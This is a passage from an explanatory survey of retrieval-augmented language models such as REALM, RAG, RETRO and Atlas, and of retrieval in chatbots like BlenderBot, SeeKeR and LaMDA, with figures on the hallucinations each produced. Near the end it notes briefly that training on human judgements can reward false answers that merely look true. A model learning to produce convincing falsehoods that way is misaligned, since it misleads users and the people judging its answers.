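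They also tested whether to update the passage encoder during training, as REALM had done and RAG had not. Each update requires rebuilding the index, which took less than two minutes for a collection of 68,000 passages. Rebuilding it every 100 steps raised the share of questions whose right passage ranked first from 39.0 to 47.8 percent under RAG's method. For Wikipedia, one rebuild took six hours on four graphics processors, so the same schedule would have added 1,200 hours to one experiment. Rebuilding the Wikipedia index only every few thousand steps brought marginal gains. RAG's fixed passage encoder was therefore a sensible compromise for Wikipedia, but probably a poor choice for a small corpus.

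Joint training has returned in search agents, models that search several times before answering. Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training favours those that earn a reward, such as one for a correct final answer. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training the agent and using its searches to train the retriever. *CoSearch* (2026) trains an agent together with a model that ranks the documents, and reports answer scores 6.6 percent higher than those of the earlier agent Search-R1.

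The corpus may matter more than any of these methods. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many such experiments use. Filling the gaps improved results by more than the differences between training algorithms.

### Factuality and sources

Guu and colleagues wanted REALM to store knowledge in "a more modular and interpretable way", and argued that users would need provenance to trust an answer. Their evidence for interpretability consisted of examples. In one, the task was to fill in the name "Fermat" in a sentence about prime numbers and geometry. BERT assigned the name a probability close to zero, while REALM retrieved a passage about a Fermat prime and assigned the name a probability of 0.129. They did not measure how often retrieved passages supported REALM's answers, and their announcement listed applications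 that need "interpretable provenance" among the directions for future work.

They did propose a way to measure a document's influence, which they called retrieval utility:

RU(z|x) = log p(y|z,x) − log p(y|∅,x),

where ∅ is the null document. If the right word has a probability of 0.8 with the passage and 0.2 without it, the utility is log 4, or about 1.4. A value near zero means that the model would have given much the same answer anyway. This was sometimes a real problem. When Guu and colleagues gave REALM a newer copy of Wikipedia, it could fill in the name of the actor Jennifer Lawrence's production company's founder from a page that had not existed before. But it named Thatcher as the British prime minister with both the old copy and the new one, presumably from its parameters.

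Lewis and colleagues measured factuality, which the DrQA, ORQA and DPR papers did not. They showed people 452 pairs of *Jeopardy!* clues and asked which clue in each pair was more factual, the one by BART or the one by RAG-Token. They defined a statement as factual if trusted outside sources could corroborate it, and encouraged the raters to look things up online.

| Judgement | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
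| RAG more factual | 42.7% |
| BART more factual | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority | 20.8% |

For Washington, for example, BART generated a clue saying that the state has the most counties in the country, which is false. RAG-Token generated one saying that it is the only state named after a president. Since RAG's generator was itself a BART model, the study is good evidence that retrieval made these clues more accurate. It doesn't report RAG's error rate, though both clues were poor in more than a sixth of the pairs. The broader claim that RAG "hallucinates" less was based on this study and on Lewis and colleagues' reading of sample answers to web questions.

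The raters judged whether the clues were true, not whether RAG's passages supported them. An answer can be true without support in the retrieved text, as happened with AskMSR. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer to a question from Natural Questions, RAG still gave it 11.8 percent of the time. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that copy answers from passages. It does improve accuracy, but a reader who checked the passages might find no support for the answer. Even the Hemingway clue came partly from BART's parameters. The passages strongly influenced the first word of each title, but BART could complete the titles without them.

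Lewis and colleagues called provenance an open problem, and said RAG was interpretable to some degree because people can read and edit its corpus. They tested editing by swapping in an older index. They came closest to testing provenance on FEVER. For 71 percent of claims, RAG's top-ranked passage came from an article with annotated evidence, and for 90 percent, at least one of the top ten passages did. The passages themselves may not have contained that evidence. The researchers left out FEVER's task of selecting evidence sentences because they used a different copy of Wikipedia from FEVER's. Izacard and Grave made no claims about the factuality, provenance or interpretability of Fusion-in-Decoder.

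Several of RAG's builders soon helped create a stricter test. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) linked eleven datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia and added scores that credit an answer only if the system also finds the right source page. Systems did badly on these scores, which Petroni and colleagues took as a sign that researchers needed to work on explaining answers. On one dataset, ELI5, which asks for paragraph-long explanations, RAG ranked an annotated source page first for only 11 percent of questions.

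Even a relevant source may have had no effect on the answer. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system with the best combined KILT score on ELI5. Its retriever started from REALM's but was not trained jointly with the generator. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, the answers' word overlap with reference answers barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2. In one comparison, people preferred the answers written with retrieved passages 40 percent of the time and those written with random passages 33 percent of the time. In another, they slightly preferred the random version. Overlap within the dataset partly explains these results. At least 81 percent of the ELI5 questions held out for validation reworded a training question, so the generator could often answer without the retrieved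 passages. RAG's short answers did depend on its corpus, since they changed when the index changed, but a system that listed its retrieved passages under a long answer could be citing text it had not used.

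## Language models with very large text stores

REALM and RAG searched Wikipedia, mostly to answer questions. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built three models to search larger stores of text, or to use a store to predict any kind of text. They hoped the store could hold knowledge that would otherwise take up parameters. kNN-LM searches its store for every word, RETRO every 64 tokens, and Atlas once per question.

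### kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, suspected that language models are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should be followed by much the same words, even if they can't name a Dickens novel. Their method, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), uses this similarity to look up the next word.

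It first runs a trained language model over a collection of text and saves an entry for each token. The entry contains 1,024 numbers that the model computed from the preceding words, and the token that came next. To continue a new context x, kNN-LM finds the stored contexts with the most similar numbers. Each one votes for the word that followed it, and closer contexts count for more:

p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ exp(−d_i),

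where the sum runs over the retrieved contexts that were followed by y, and d_i is the distance to each. kNN-LM then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x).

One test passage describes a singer who made her debut as Micaela in Bizet's *Carmen*. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the only candidates for the last word are "Carmen" and "opera", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The store returns two contexts followed by "Carmen", at distances 1 and 2, and one followed by "opera", at distance 2. The weights are e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.50 for "Carmen" and e⁻² = 0.14 for "opera", which normalize to probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. With λ = 0.25, the probability of "Carmen" rises to 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and that of "opera" falls to 0.65. In the actual test, the model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167 and the store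 gave it 0.624, which would combine to 0.28 with the same λ.

The usual score for such predictions is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) ],

where w_1 to w_N are the words of the test text. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it had chosen blindly among ten words each time. Lower is better. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. The typical probability of the right word (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 5.4 to 6.2 percent.

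The store held only the model's own training text, so the model gained from looking up text it had already seen. To test whether parameters could do the same job, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second network until it had memorised that text perfectly. Mixing in its predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the store on the same data. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 reached by the same model trained on all 3 billion without a store.

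That suggested that a store could replace a good deal of training, but the model had only 247 million parameters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that the gain on WikiText-103 shrank from 3.41 points for a model with 82 million parameters to 0.80 for one with 774 million.

Better perplexity didn't lead to better writing. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), three English teachers and editors compared passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote with and without the text store. They preferred the ones without it 51 percent of the time. A rough check for made-up names showed no improvement. The store improved the predictions for only 42 percent of tokens, but some of those improvements were large enough to lower the overall perplexity. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested the method on 22 datasets and found that it could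 help with tasks that depend on memory but did poorly on reasoning.

### RETRO

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer). Larger models benefit from both more computation and more memorised text, and RETRO was meant to separate the two by getting the text from a store. It saves one embedding per chunk of 64 tokens rather than 1,024 numbers per token, which reduces the storage needed for Wikipedia from about 15 terabytes, before compression, to 215 gigabytes.

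In one example from the RETRO paper, the model takes "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build" as the first chunk and continues the text.

1. BERT, whose parameters stay fixed, turns the chunk into an embedding.
2. RETRO finds the stored chunks with the closest embeddings, normally two during training. It fetches each one together with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. One of these neighbours explains that beavers gnaw down trees with their large front teeth.
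3. A small encoder turns each neighbour into 128 vectors, one per token. It also receives the main model's representation of the beaver chunk, so the encoding can reflect what the text is about.
4. The main model writes the next chunk, and about a third of its layers consult the neighbours through chunked cross-attention. For a token with vector h, such a layer gives each neighbour vector y_j a weight a_j ∝ exp(y_j K Qᵀ h) and adds Σ_j a_j y_j V to h. The model learns the matrices K, Q and V in training.
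5. The finished chunk becomes the query for the next search.

The only neighbours RETRO can use when writing a chunk are those retrieved with the text before it, because the chunk's own words don't exist yet. The first chunk therefore has no neighbours. In the example, RETRO went on to describe beavers cutting down trees with their strong teeth. With retrieval switched off, it drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded from such samples that retrieval reduces hallucination, but they did not measure the effect.

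Because RETRO kept BERT fixed, it could find the neighbours for all the training text in advance and, unlike REALM, never had to rebuild the index. This made a huge store practical, and RETRO retrieved from 600 billion tokens in training and 1.75 trillion in testing.

The largest RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters. On the Pile, a varied collection of texts, it predicted most of the subsets better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion). The store did not help on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. RETRO also did less well at answering questions. After training on Natural Questions, it scored 45.5, about 6 points below Fusion-in-Decoder, which had about a tenth of the parameters.

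### Overlap between the store and the test

A model can predict a test document very well if its text store contains a copy. RETRO's results on WikiText-103 show how large this effect can be.

| Store | Tokens in store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| A tenth of the full store | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| Full store | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 26 percent, which is hard to believe for text without a close match in the store. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed documents that closely resembled test documents, but they acknowledged that some overlapping text remained.

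Because some test text overlapped with the training data, RETRO's developers also scored it on only the test chunks whose longest match with similar training text was eight tokens or fewer. RETRO still beat a model of similar size without retrieval on these chunks, and on Wikipedia articles written or heavily revised after the text store was complete. The developers concluded that overlap explained only a modest part of the gain.

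Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, examined individual tokens instead. They rebuilt a small RETRO, in which retrieval lowered the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 11 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved neighbours. Retrieval slightly raised the overall loss on the other tokens. When a token and the four before it all matched a neighbour, the loss was 6 percent of its level for tokens without a match. Even a chunk that passed the eight-token test could therefore have benefited a lot from copying.

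Some of the copying that this analysis counts as overlap is legitimate, since a model that looks up who founded a company has to copy the founder's name. But copying a standard block of code also lowers the loss, and the gain was largest on code (42 percent) and smallest on Wikipedia (3 percent). Norlund and colleagues used about 2.5 percent as much data as DeepMind, so a full-sized RETRO may have done more than copy. Still, RETRO's results on the Pile are better evidence that a small model can predict text resembling its store than that it can match a model 24 times its size in general.

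### Atlas

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, asked whether a model needs to store many facts in its parameters to learn a new task from a few examples. Atlas combines a dense retriever with a Fusion-in-Decoder model of up to 11 billion parameters. Its store held 37 million Wikipedia passages and 350 million from the web. Like REALM, it trained both parts together by filling in missing text, but it used a simpler rule for the retriever, called perplexity distillation. Each retrieved document d_k gets a target probability based on how likely it makes the right output a for a query q:

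target_k = p(a | d_k, q) / Σ_i p(a | d_i, q).

Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards these targets. In the Buckingham Palace example, "pounds" had probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.05 with the three documents, so the documents' targets would be 0.11, 0.84 and 0.05. REALM's rule also used the retriever's current probabilities, so it gave a useful document little credit if the retriever had ranked it low.

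Pretraining with retrieved text made a large difference. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions for a 3-billion-parameter version of the model that was then trained on only 64 questions.

| Use of retrieval | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Only when learning the task | 9.0 |
| Also in pretraining, with a fixed retriever | 39.9 |
| Also in pretraining, with a trained retriever | 45.0 |

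Most of the gain came from teaching the language model to read retrieved passages, and training the retriever added another 5 points. With 1,024 examples per task, training the retriever during pretraining barely changed the average over three tasks.

The full Atlas scored 42.4 on Natural Questions with 64 examples, ahead of the 39.6 scored by Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, 49 times as many as Atlas. The comparison favours Atlas somewhat, because Atlas was fine-tuned on the 64 examples, while PaLM was only given examples in its prompt. PaLM also had no retrieval. In an earlier experiment, Gopher used Google Search for retrieval and scored 38.4 with 15 examples, about the same as the 38.7 that Atlas scored with those examples.

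Atlas did less well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With five examples per subject, it scored 47.9 percent, better than GPT-3 (43.9) but far behind DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5), which has 70 billion parameters. Retrieval was a better substitute for parameters on factual questions than on exams that also require reasoning.

Izacard and colleagues also tested whether they could update Atlas by replacing its store. They trained it on questions with answers from 2017, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal), and then swapped in a 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Without retraining, Atlas gave the 2020 answer (Everton for Walcott) to 53.1 percent of the questions and the 2017 answer to 10.2 percent. T5, which had no store, gave the 2020 answer to 2.9 percent.

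### NVIDIA's replications

DeepMind did not release RETRO's code or the trained model, so researchers at NVIDIA rebuilt it with up to 9.5 billion parameters. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that RETRO had much lower perplexity than an ordinary GPT-style model trained on the same text (8.10 against 10.18 at 1.5 billion parameters). But at 9.5 billion parameters, RETRO's average accuracy on nine language tasks was only half a percentage point higher than the GPT-style model's (60.5 percent against 60.0).

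In tests of factuality, retrieval from a store of 330 billion tokens brought only small gains. When the models always chose the most likely word, retrieval reduced the share of names in their output that did not appear in reference material from 39.9 to 37.4 percent. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 23.4 to 24.8 percent.

Question answering depended heavily on where the retrieved text went. The scores below are for Natural Questions, after training on the task.

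| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GPT without passages | 36.1 |
| RETRO, passages through cross-attention only | 40.9 |
| GPT, passages in its ordinary input | 50.9 |
| RETRO++, best passage in its input and the rest through cross-attention | 54.1 |

An ordinary model with passages in its input got most of the benefit, and pretraining with retrieval added about 3 points.

NVIDIA then scaled RETRO up to 48 billion parameters. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) continued training a 43-billion-parameter GPT model on another 100 billion tokens, with retrieval from a store of 1.2 trillion tokens. After training on instructions, the resulting model did about 7 percent better on question answering and reading comprehension than a GPT model with the same training data, when both had passages in their prompts. Surprisingly, it did just as well with RETRO's encoder and cross-attention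 switched off (38.9 on Natural Questions, against 38.6 with them on). Pretraining with retrieval seems to have made the main model better at using text in its prompt.

### Why products took another route

Leading chat products search the web and put the results in the model's prompt. Their developers do not appear to have explained publicly why they did not build retrieval into pretraining, so any account of their reasons is partly inference.

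Training RETRO from scratch took about 25 percent more GPU time than training an ordinary model. RETRO also worked in fixed chunks, so prompts shorter than 64 tokens had to be padded to that length before it could retrieve anything. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to update an index of trillions of tokens the way REALM and Atlas updated theirs.

The extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding retrieval to the finished 43-billion-parameter model took only 2.58 percent more GPU time. A more likely reason is that developers could get most of the benefit by simply putting retrieved text in the prompt, which works with any model and any search engine, including one that covers today's news. Atlas had to be trained to read retrieved passages, but instruction tuning may teach much of the same skill. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning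 raised the score of an ordinary GPT with retrieved passages from 24.4 to 29.8 on Natural Questions, without training on that task. Replacing that GPT with RETRO++ added only about 1.5 points.

### External memory since 2024

Researchers have kept testing very large stores, often with ordinary models. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) released an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that, on knowledge-heavy tasks, small models using it could beat larger models without retrieval.

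In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them retrieved text only at test time. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter provided 91 percent of the largest gain they observed. Their largest stores had only 20 tokens per parameter, so stores with trillions of tokens might still provide further gains. Retrieving text that a model had already trained on gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of retrieving new text, which fits the earlier finding from kNN-LM. Perplexity was again a poor guide to usefulness, since retrieval improved perplexity most for small models but, on most of the multiple-choice tests, improved accuracy more for large ones.

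Other researchers have returned to changing pretraining. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) used a small annotator model to find facts about people, places and things in the training text, and moved those facts into a database. The resulting models had lower perplexity and were more precise about facts than standard models, with no loss in general language understanding.

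DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, stores learned vectors instead of text. It uses the last few tokens to look up vectors in a table, and a gate suppresses them if they don't fit the context. Of two 27-billion-parameter models that used equal computation, the one with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning test. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, with the table, the model's early layers don't have to reconstruct familiar names and phrases. A table of 100 billion parameters could sit in ordinary computer memory and slow the model by less than 3 percent. But its entries are numbers learned in training, so users cannot read them or trace a fact to a source.

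## Retrieval in chatbots, 2018 to 2022

A question-answering system can return nothing when it finds no answer, and researchers can score its answers by checking whether they exactly match an answer key. A chatbot has to reply fluently on any subject the user picks, and an answer key can't list every acceptable reply. Exact match therefore doesn't work for chatbots, so a chatbot could invent facts without losing points on a benchmark.

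A chatbot can avoid mistakes by saying very little, but this makes it dull. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) mention a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70 percent for sensible replies, more than some large models. Developers therefore also wanted replies to be specific and interesting, which usually requires stating facts.

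Language models could make false statements that sounded specific. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3 describing Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, as a former Go champion who worked at "Google/DeepMind". It also listed several prizes. Cho himself identified the false statements, but few users would have known enough to do so.

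### Wizard of Wikipedia

Facebook made the first large attempt to give chatbots a source to draw on. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) wrote that dialogue models of the time would "generate and hope", producing generic remarks from the knowledge stored in their parameters. To train a better model, they needed conversations in which they knew what each speaker had read.

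For the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, pairs of crowdworkers chatted about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or toga parties. One played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each reply, the wizard, but not the apprentice, saw Wikipedia passages that DrQA's retriever had found for the topic and the last two messages. The wizard clicked on the most useful sentence, or on "no sentence used", and wrote a reply without simply repeating the source. In a conversation about ice cream, for example, a wizard read about bacon ice cream and asked whether the apprentice had heard of it. The dataset has 22,311 conversations.

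Dinan and colleagues then trained models to take the wizard's place. Their best model for writing new replies had two stages. The first turned the conversation and each retrieved sentence into vectors and chose the sentence whose vector had the highest dot product with the conversation's. The second wrote the reply from the conversation and the chosen sentence. In training, they sometimes left the sentence out of the second stage's input so that it would work better when the first stage chose badly. The first stage chose the same sentence as the wizard only about a quarter of the time, but there were about 61 sentences to choose from, and several could presumably lead to a good reply.

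People chatted with the models and rated how much they liked the conversation from 1 to 5. On topics that had appeared in training, access to Wikipedia raised the rating of the model that wrote its own replies from 2.11 to 2.92. A model that reused replies written by people scored 3.43 with Wikipedia and 3.33 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Human partners scored 4.13 but shared fewer words with the topic's Wikipedia page than any of the models did, so similarity to Wikipedia's text does not explain their higher rating.

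These ratings do not measure whether the models' statements were true. Dinan and colleagues wanted chatbots to be knowledgeable and engaging, and did not measure accuracy. In one conversation, the two-stage model said that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers, and then that the original showers were not man-made.

### Measuring invented facts

Shuster and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce hallucination. They trained BART, T5 and a smaller version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot on the wizards' conversations, with and without retrieval from all of Wikipedia. They tried RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder and a combination called FiD-RAG, which trains the retriever by RAG's method, then gives the passages it retrieves to Fusion-in-Decoder. Training the retriever this way helped because DPR had learned to retrieve passages for questions, and a conversation is a rather different kind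 of query.

Their automatic measure, Knowledge F1, compares a reply with the sentence that the human wizard had used at the same point:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the reply + words in the wizard's sentence).

Suppose the wizard used the sentence "The word armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish", which has nine words. The reply "Armadillo means little armoured one in Spanish" has seven words, all of them in the sentence, and scores 14/16, or 0.88. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" makes the reply false but only lowers its score to 12/16, or 0.75. "They live in South America" is true but scores only 0.14, because the wizard used a different fact. Knowledge F1 therefore measures whether a model uses the same knowledge as a person would, and is only indirectly related to truth.

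In conversations about familiar topics, retrieval with RAG raised BART's Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0 (out of 100). The human wizards' replies scored 35.9, while BART scored 61.2 when given the wizard's source sentence. A very high score can therefore mean only that a model copies more than a person would.

In a more direct test, researchers from the same laboratory judged about 100 replies from each model on topics that were not in the training data. They marked whether each reply contained some correct knowledge and, separately, whether any of it was false or mixed up different facts, so a single reply could receive both marks.

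| Model | Passages | Some correct knowledge | Some hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | None | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The best system cut the hallucination rate from 68.2 to 7.9 percent. Retrieving more passages increased hallucination, although Fusion-in-Decoder had answered questions better with 100 passages than with 10. RAG-Token also hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence. It can draw on a different passage for each word, which makes it easier to combine facts that don't belong together. Most of the retrieval models were somewhat less engaging than plain BART, apparently because some relied too heavily on the retrieved text.

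The annotators saw the conversation, the wizard's reply and the text that reply was based on. For models with retrieval, they also saw the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. This let them catch replies that contradicted those texts or confused two people. For example, they could easily reject BART's claim that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. If neither text mentioned a claim, they had to know the answer, look it up or mark the reply "unclear".

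Annotators were less able to notice errors in Wikipedia itself or facts that had gone out of date. FiD-RAG generated a statement that Henry was the manager of Monaco, which Shuster and colleagues did not count as false because it had been true when they copied Wikipedia. Annotators also could not tell whether a model had used the passage or had produced a matching statement without it. The extra passage made the retrieval models' true statements easier to confirm and probably revealed which models used retrieval. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

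### BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR

BlenderBot 2, which Facebook released in 2021, searched the web because a fixed copy of Wikipedia lacks recent events, such as last night's match. It used a method from *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021). One model reads the whole conversation and writes a search query, since a message such as "Who else was in it?" makes a poor query on its own. A search engine returns web pages, and a Fusion-in-Decoder model reads five of them along with the conversation and writes the reply.

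Komeili and colleagues trained one model to write search queries and another to write replies, using a new set of 9,633 conversations in which one speaker, called the wizard, could search the web. The wizards searched on 85 percent of their turns, and Wikipedia accounted for less than 9 percent of the sites they used. The query model learned from the searches they typed, and the reply model learned from what they wrote after reading the results.

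Crowdworkers who chatted with Komeili and colleagues' system marked 5.3 percent of its replies as factually incorrect, against 7.1 percent for a BART model without search. Each system was rated on about 760 replies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are also suspiciously low, since Shuster and colleagues had found hallucinations in 68.2 percent of replies from a BART model without retrieval. The conversations and training data differed, but much of the tenfold gap between the two BART results probably arose because Shuster's in-house annotators had source texts in front of them, while the crowdworkers rated replies as they chatted.

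Search also introduced new kinds of errors. The query could omit an important word, such as "Elsewhere" when a user asked about a venue with that name. The model could retrieve the right pages but combine their information incorrectly, for example by crediting Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow" because the two had collaborated on other songs. It could also produce a generic reply that didn't use the search results.

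SeeKeR was an attempt to fix the last two problems. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, ran one model three times for each reply, with a special marker to indicate the task:

1. In the search step, the model writes a query for a search engine.
2. In the knowledge step, it reads the results and copies out the most relevant phrase or sentence.
3. In the response step, it reads the conversation and the copied text and writes the reply.

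BlenderBot 2 found the relevant facts and phrased a reply in a single step. SeeKeR first copies out the relevant facts and then phrases a reply, so developers can see which step went wrong. In conversations with crowdworkers, 46.5 percent of SeeKeR's replies were knowledgeable, against 27.9 percent for BlenderBot 2. The share marked incorrect was similar, at 3.9 percent for SeeKeR and 4.2 percent for BlenderBot 2, even though SeeKeR stated facts much more often.

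Checkers who could search the web found far more errors. In a separate test, Shuster and colleagues asked models to continue the sentence "In recent developments we have learned the following about…" for 100 topics in the news in January 2022. The version of SeeKeR in this test was built on GPT-2 and had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Contains something true | Contains something false | Mentions recent events |
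|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 58% | 62% | 4% |
| SeeKeR | 43% | 58% | 15% |
| SeeKeR, with "January 2022" added to each query | 43% | 51% | 19% |

Search lowered a small model's rate of false statements to about that of GPT-3, but more than half of its answers still contained a false statement. Even with the improved queries, the model produced recent news less than a fifth of the time. SeeKeR credited the critic Terry Teachout with Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* because a page it retrieved mentioned both writers.

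Sometimes a chatbot retrieved and used a source correctly, but the source itself was wrong. SeeKeR, for example, gave the film director Wong Kar-wai's year of birth as 1956. This was supported by the film database IMDb and could be traced to it, but was presumably false. Wikipedia gave the year as 1958.

### LaMDA

Google's LaMDA, a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters, drafts a reply, then looks up the facts. It sends a query to a "toolset" made up of a calculator, a translator and a search system. Depending on the result, it either sends another query (up to a limit, such as four) or writes the final reply. Google trained it on examples from crowdworkers, who researched the claims in its drafts and rewrote the drafts with links to sources.

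In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is hardly possible, since he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names and found no connection, but it found a page about her earlier work in Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply left out Miró, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the page.

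Thoppilan and colleagues wanted users to be able to check LaMDA's claims, and defined two measures of how well sources supported them:

groundedness = (replies whose claims a source supports) / (replies that make claims),

informativeness = (replies whose claims a source supports) / (all replies).

Groundedness covers only replies that make claims about the outside world, so "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source. If 60 of 100 replies make such claims and sources support the claims in 45, groundedness is 75 percent (45 of 60) and informativeness is 45 percent (45 of 100). A chatbot could raise its groundedness by making only a few safe claims, but this would lower its informativeness.

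Crowdworkers checked replies to 784 turns from the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Groundedness rose from 57.9 percent for the largest model before any fine-tuning to 73.2 percent for the finished LaMDA. Fine-tuning for quality and safety alone raised it to 67.9 percent, and training the model to use the toolset added only about 5 points more. Informativeness also rose with that fine-tuning, from 41.3 to 50.5 percent, so the first 10 points did not come from making fewer claims. A LaMDA with 8 billion parameters reached 64.6 percent groundedness, higher than the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. That gives some support to the hope for smaller models, though the toolset was only part of the difference.

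More than a quarter of the finished model's replies that made claims still lacked support. Thoppilan and colleagues also reported a "citation accuracy" of 65 percent, which is the share of replies with claims, other than well-known facts, that cited a web address. The name is misleading because a link counts even if the page doesn't support the claim. Raters of DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from later in 2022, judged separately whether the evidence supported the reply.

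LaMDA's own examples include wrong answers. It had a calculator, but when asked how many apples remain after 18,371 of 184,624 are given away, it replied "6" and linked to a homework-help site. In another conversation, it correctly told a user twice that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, giving a link the first time. When the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, it said he had brought back moon rocks.

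### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta, formerly Facebook, put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that extends SeeKeR's three steps. The model first decides whether to search, and can also look up notes from earlier in the conversation. Users could click on a reply to see the query, the chosen web page and the text that the model had taken from it. This made replies easier to trace to their sources than LaMDA's, which gave users at most a link.

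Users still had to check the source themselves. Shuster and colleagues had trained the knowledge step to copy from documents to avoid made-up facts, but a model that copies from a false page will repeat the falsehood. Komeili and colleagues had warned about this a year earlier and called fact-checking "a separate area". BlenderBot 3's safeguards were aimed mainly at offensive language. A classifier and a list of keywords screened each reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either flagged it. It also had prepared messages for a few sensitive topics, such as self-harm and COVID-19. None of the safeguards Shuster and colleagues describe checked whether a retrieved page was true.

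BlenderBot 3's replies were also often poor for other reasons. In a test with crowdworkers before the release, 64.8 percent of its replies were good, compared with 33.2 percent of BlenderBot 2's.

Meta hoped that feedback from the public would improve later versions. Users could give a reply a thumbs down and choose a reason, but one option was "Nonsensical / Incorrect", which grouped plausible falsehoods with gibberish. Users could report only the errors they noticed, and some would mislead the system on purpose. On a benchmark that simulated such users, the error rate after training rose from 4 to 31 percent when half the users were trolls. The best method for filtering out their contributions reduced it to 12 percent.

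## Evidence-backed answers as a route to truthful AI

In 2021, researchers who worried about the safety of more capable AI systems took up retrieval for a somewhat different reason than chatbot builders had. Developers had begun training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards falsehoods that look true. Retrieved sources might help them judge which answers are true.

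### A standard for truthful AI

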